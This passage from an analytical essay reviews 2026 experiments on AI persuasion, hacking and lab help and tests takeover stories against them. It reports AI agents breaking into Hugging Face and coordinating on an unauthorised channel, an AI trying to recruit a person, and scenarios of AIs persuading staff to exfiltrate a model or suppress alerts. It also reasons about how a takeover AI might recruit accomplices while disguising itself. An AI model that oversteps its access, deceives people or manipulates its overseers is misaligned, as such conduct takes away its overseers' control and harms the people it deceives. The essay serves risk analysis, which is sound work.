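The AI was more persuasive than people on all ten issues. Among people who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. In a test with real donations, people who talked to an AI gave Save the Children about 21p more out of a £1 bonus than people who'd had an unrelated chat. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by about 7p.

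### Charisma or sheer volume

These results are relevant to Scott Alexander's argument that the most charismatic humans can't be near the limit of possible charisma, because otherwise many talented people would be clustered just below it.

The human persuaders in the June 2026 experiments do seem to have performed similarly. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate score for each of them, and within each group, people typically differed from one another by less than a point. The AIs in the same analysis averaged 13.9 points and the best human scored 9.9, even though Alexander's reasoning would take the similar human scores as a sign that people were near a ceiling. Each debater had only about 20 conversations, so the researchers may have missed some real differences in talent. They also found that typing speed was probably the main thing holding the humans back.

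The debaters wrote an average of 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AIs wrote 294 words in less than a second. An AI restricted to human length and speed lost its entire lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. People who talked to the slower AI rated its arguments as weaker and said they learned less, but their enjoyment fell only about half as much.

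Alexander's conclusion therefore holds for text conversations, since the best human persuader is clearly not the limit. But the experiments don't support his picture of a superhuman Bill Clinton, because an AI using the same number of words as a well-prepared debater was about as persuasive. They also left out voice and video, and Alexander imagined an AI speaking through an extremely attractive avatar, as Agent-5 does.

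An AI that persuades by making more claims may soon reach its listener's limits. In these experiments, each doubling of the number of claims added roughly the same amount of persuasion. Going from 12 claims to 37, about 1.6 doublings, added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, another 10 points would take nearly four more doublings, or about 540 claims in one conversation. At the same density of claims, that would be about 28,000 words, which take almost two hours to read. This is a rough extrapolation, and a more capable AI might find better arguments instead of adding more of them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) mention communication theories that propose hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded, but they didn't find where any such limits lie.

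Even so, the plot of *AI 2027* needs only a lobbyist's skill, and current models already exceed that in writing.

### People who can stop reading

The researchers paid people in these experiments to talk to a stranger about politics, and campaigners rarely get so much attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that AI can win over a voter for $48–75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving would help a campaign but would hardly be enough for an AI to take over a country.

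Tadepalli looked for AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found very little. One campaign used a chatbot to canvass voters by text message, and only 1.7% of them replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more. Even if the chatbot had moved every voter who replied by 13 points, the average shift among all the voters it contacted would have been about 0.2 points.

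Tadepalli also observes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-made advertisements but did worse than the polls had predicted. This is much weaker evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and advertisements don't involve conversation. The tiny response rate is more informative because text messages are close to what researchers have tested.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried to avoid the problem of attention by putting persuasion inside a chatbot that people were using anyway. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that secretly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had the ordinary chatbot, followed by a single conversation in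 which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of secret argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

This is a serious problem for plots in which an AI quietly shifts the views of a whole population. Kastner's chief executive relies partly on this kind of persuasion, though he also controls what people see on social media, which the experiment didn't test. The problem is smaller for plots in which an AI advises officials. An official who has to decide on a robot factory will ask the AI about it, whereas a voter may go weeks without mentioning economic policy. The AI can then argue openly for its recommendation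 and hide only its motive, which is closer to the single open conversation than to the eight weeks of hints.

The officials in *AI 2027* also consult the AI for hours every day, whereas campaigners would pay a great deal for a few minutes of their attention. A real minister would have better-informed colleagues and more reason to be careful than the average participant, so the 21-point figure can't be applied to a cabinet meeting. But the experiments suggest that an AI would gain more from a few people who consult it than from millions who don't, and most recent plots that rely on persuasion take that approach.

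### From a changed answer to an accomplice

People who change their answers in a survey may not change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to act. They asked AIs to persuade 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates. An AI conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in another.

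Across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, the researchers found practically no correlation between the effect on people's support for a petition and the effect on whether they signed it. An AI that is good at changing opinions is therefore not necessarily good at recruiting helpers. Instructions to use facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions, but produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies in the second experiment. An AI that could choose freely among all the strategies did best.

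The AI changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but the signatures it gained came mainly from people who already did. This fits the recruitment scenes in several stories. The committee in *AI 2027* already wants to continue, and the countries that host Veld's Agent-4 already fear America. An AI in this position has to get sympathetic people to act, which the experiments suggest is easier than converting opponents and then getting them to act.

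But signing a petition takes a minute and perhaps brings some unwanted email, while the human accomplice in a takeover story may risk a job, a prison sentence or everybody's life. Nobody has run an experiment in which an AI tries to recruit people for something like that, and it is hard to see how anybody could do it ethically. The results on small favours are fairly good evidence about accomplices like the one in Yudkowsky's protein plot, who think they are only mixing some chemicals, but very poor evidence about a general who knowingly betrays a government.

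An accomplice also has to stay persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to people five to ten months after their conversations, the AIs' effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The AIs' effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered people another chance to give about four and a half months later. An AI could renew its influence by talking to the same person every week, but it would have to give them a reason to keep talking, such as useful advice.

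Other people may talk to the accomplice too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The AI could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, and people who heard arguments for the theory trusted AI more afterwards, but later corrections reversed the rise in belief. This supports Veld's decision to give Agent-4's opponents a competent AI of their own, which makes it harder for Agent-4 to keep governments on its side.

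Averages can also understate the danger. A campaign needs to move many voters slightly, but an AI may need only one person who agrees completely, and it can search for that person among millions. But some of the people it approaches will raise the alarm. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of agreeing to help, a 5% chance of reporting the approach to someone who can stop it, and a 94% chance of doing nothing. The AI then has a 1 in 6 chance of finding a helper before anyone reports it. If it needs three helpers, the chance falls to 1 in 216.

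These numbers are invented, but they help explain why so many fictional AIs disguise themselves. People report suspicious messages all the time, and nobody concludes from them that an AI is trying to seize power, so an AI that poses as an ordinary employer or swindler can survive many reports. It loses that protection when its helpers have to know the plan, as members of a recruited group usually do. A deceived technician is therefore a more plausible accomplice than a loyal movement, even though an AI could do more with the movement.

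### Hacking and laboratory work

Outside experiments, AIs have done more with hacking than with persuasion. Alexander had expected this. He argued in Astral Codex Ten in 2025 that AI was improving especially quickly at coding, that hackers don't need laboratory supplies, and that the world has more hackers than would-be terrorists. TakeoverBench's web page *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, which links that kind of takeover to the abilities an AI would need for it, lists four sources. Even there, the only source about an actual attack is about hacking. It is Anthropic's November 2025 report on what the company called the first reported cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated by AI.

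In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. They coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that nobody had authorised. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI safety organisation METR, is an account of the incident.

This is stronger evidence than a survey experiment in at least one respect, because nobody at Hugging Face had volunteered to take part and the company had good reason to keep intruders out. The incident also weakens one argument for human accomplices, since the agents could find enough collaborators among themselves. By contrast, *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes an AI that tried in the same month to talk a real person into helping it and failed because people were vigilant.

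One success and one failure can't establish which ability is greater. A more general reason to expect AIs to improve faster at hacking is that a break-in either works or doesn't, so an AI can practise on copies of a program and learn from each attempt within seconds. To find out whether it has persuaded somebody, it has to wait for a human to read, think and answer, and the answer may not match what that person does later. Tadepalli regards persuasion as a rare chance to test whether AI progress on tasks with checkable results carries over to vaguer real-world tasks, and thinks that so far it has not.

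The break-in makes it easy to believe that an AI could escape its developer's control, reach other companies' computers and work with copies of itself. It does little to show how the AI would get a power station built or stop an army from bombing its data centres. Alexander expects governments to come under intense pressure to step in once AIs master hacking. If he is right, an AI that began by breaking into computers would soon have to deal with officials, and might need to persuade them.

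There is less evidence that AI can help with laboratory work than that it can persuade or hack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. About half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, while the others had only the internet. Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Those with AI got somewhat further on average and did better at some individual tasks, so the models may have helped a little.

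The experiment bears on Clymer's story, in which U3 guides young laboratory workers through earbuds. But it tested mid-2025 models that answered questions from novices working alone, whereas U3 supervises paid staff at every step. It therefore gives more reason to doubt that an AI could get good laboratory work from any gullible stranger than to doubt that a more capable AI could manage a trained team.

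The evidence available in late 2026 therefore doesn't justify putting persuasion ahead of hacking, though it does justify putting both ahead of biology done by amateurs. Writers who choose persuasion anyway must have a reason other than the measured abilities of current AIs, such as the view that an AI needs things from people that it can't get by hacking.

### Stories written after the summer of 2026

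If stories reflect the evidence, those written after the middle of 2026 should rely more on hacking. The takeover would have to depend on hacking more than it does in *AI 2027*. Including a break-in wouldn't be enough, since nearly all the earlier stories have one.

The story joec published in the autumn of 2026 fits this prediction, since its AI rules through machines and hardly needs to persuade anyone. But the story opens with the AI already in control, so readers don't see how much hacking the takeover required. The AI's powers also go far beyond anything that happened to Hugging Face, and a single story is weak evidence.

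Levy and colleagues published five scenarios in September 2026 in which persuasion is central. AIs persuade a chief executive to relax safety standards, a research director to neglect a promising safety programme, an engineer to approve flawed code, a security engineer to help copy a model out of the company, and an analyst to suppress security alerts. These scenarios don't count against the prediction, because Levy and colleagues set out to study persuasion and would not have included a scenario without it. The scenarios also end at the bad decision, before any AI has gained control.

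Two of the five scenarios show a problem with the test. An AI that persuades an engineer to approve flawed code is using persuasion to break into a computer. Security experts routinely call people the weakest part of a system because they can be manipulated in this way. A story written in response to the events of 2026 could therefore contain both more hacking and more persuasion. To tell which has become more important, a reader would have to judge whether the AI could have broken in without deceiving anyone.

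News of the break-in at Hugging Face could also explain a shift towards hacking, because it may have made hacking easier for writers to imagine, just as using ChatGPT may have made persuasion easier for some to imagine. Writers who were weighing the evidence would respond to the dull results too. They would write fewer scenes in which an AI secretly sways the public, because eight weeks of such efforts achieved almost nothing in an experiment, and they would give more thought to how the AI gets people to listen.

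So far there is only modest reason to expect stories to follow evidence. In 2022, four years before the attack on Hugging Face, Branwen wrote about an AI that hacks a billion devices. Kokotajlo and colleagues put advisers at the centre of *AI 2027* when experiments still found AIs roughly as persuasive as ordinary people. Both stories were based on what their writers expected AIs to become.

People who know the evidence well can still reach very different conclusions from it. Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers, most of whom considered persuasion a leading concern, to rank the five scenarios by risk. Nearly every scenario came first on one researcher's list and last on another's. Researchers who gave low ratings mostly thought about the obstacles, such as systems that monitor what an AI tells its users, while those who gave high ratings tended to assume that the AI had got past them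 and then asked how well persuasion would work.
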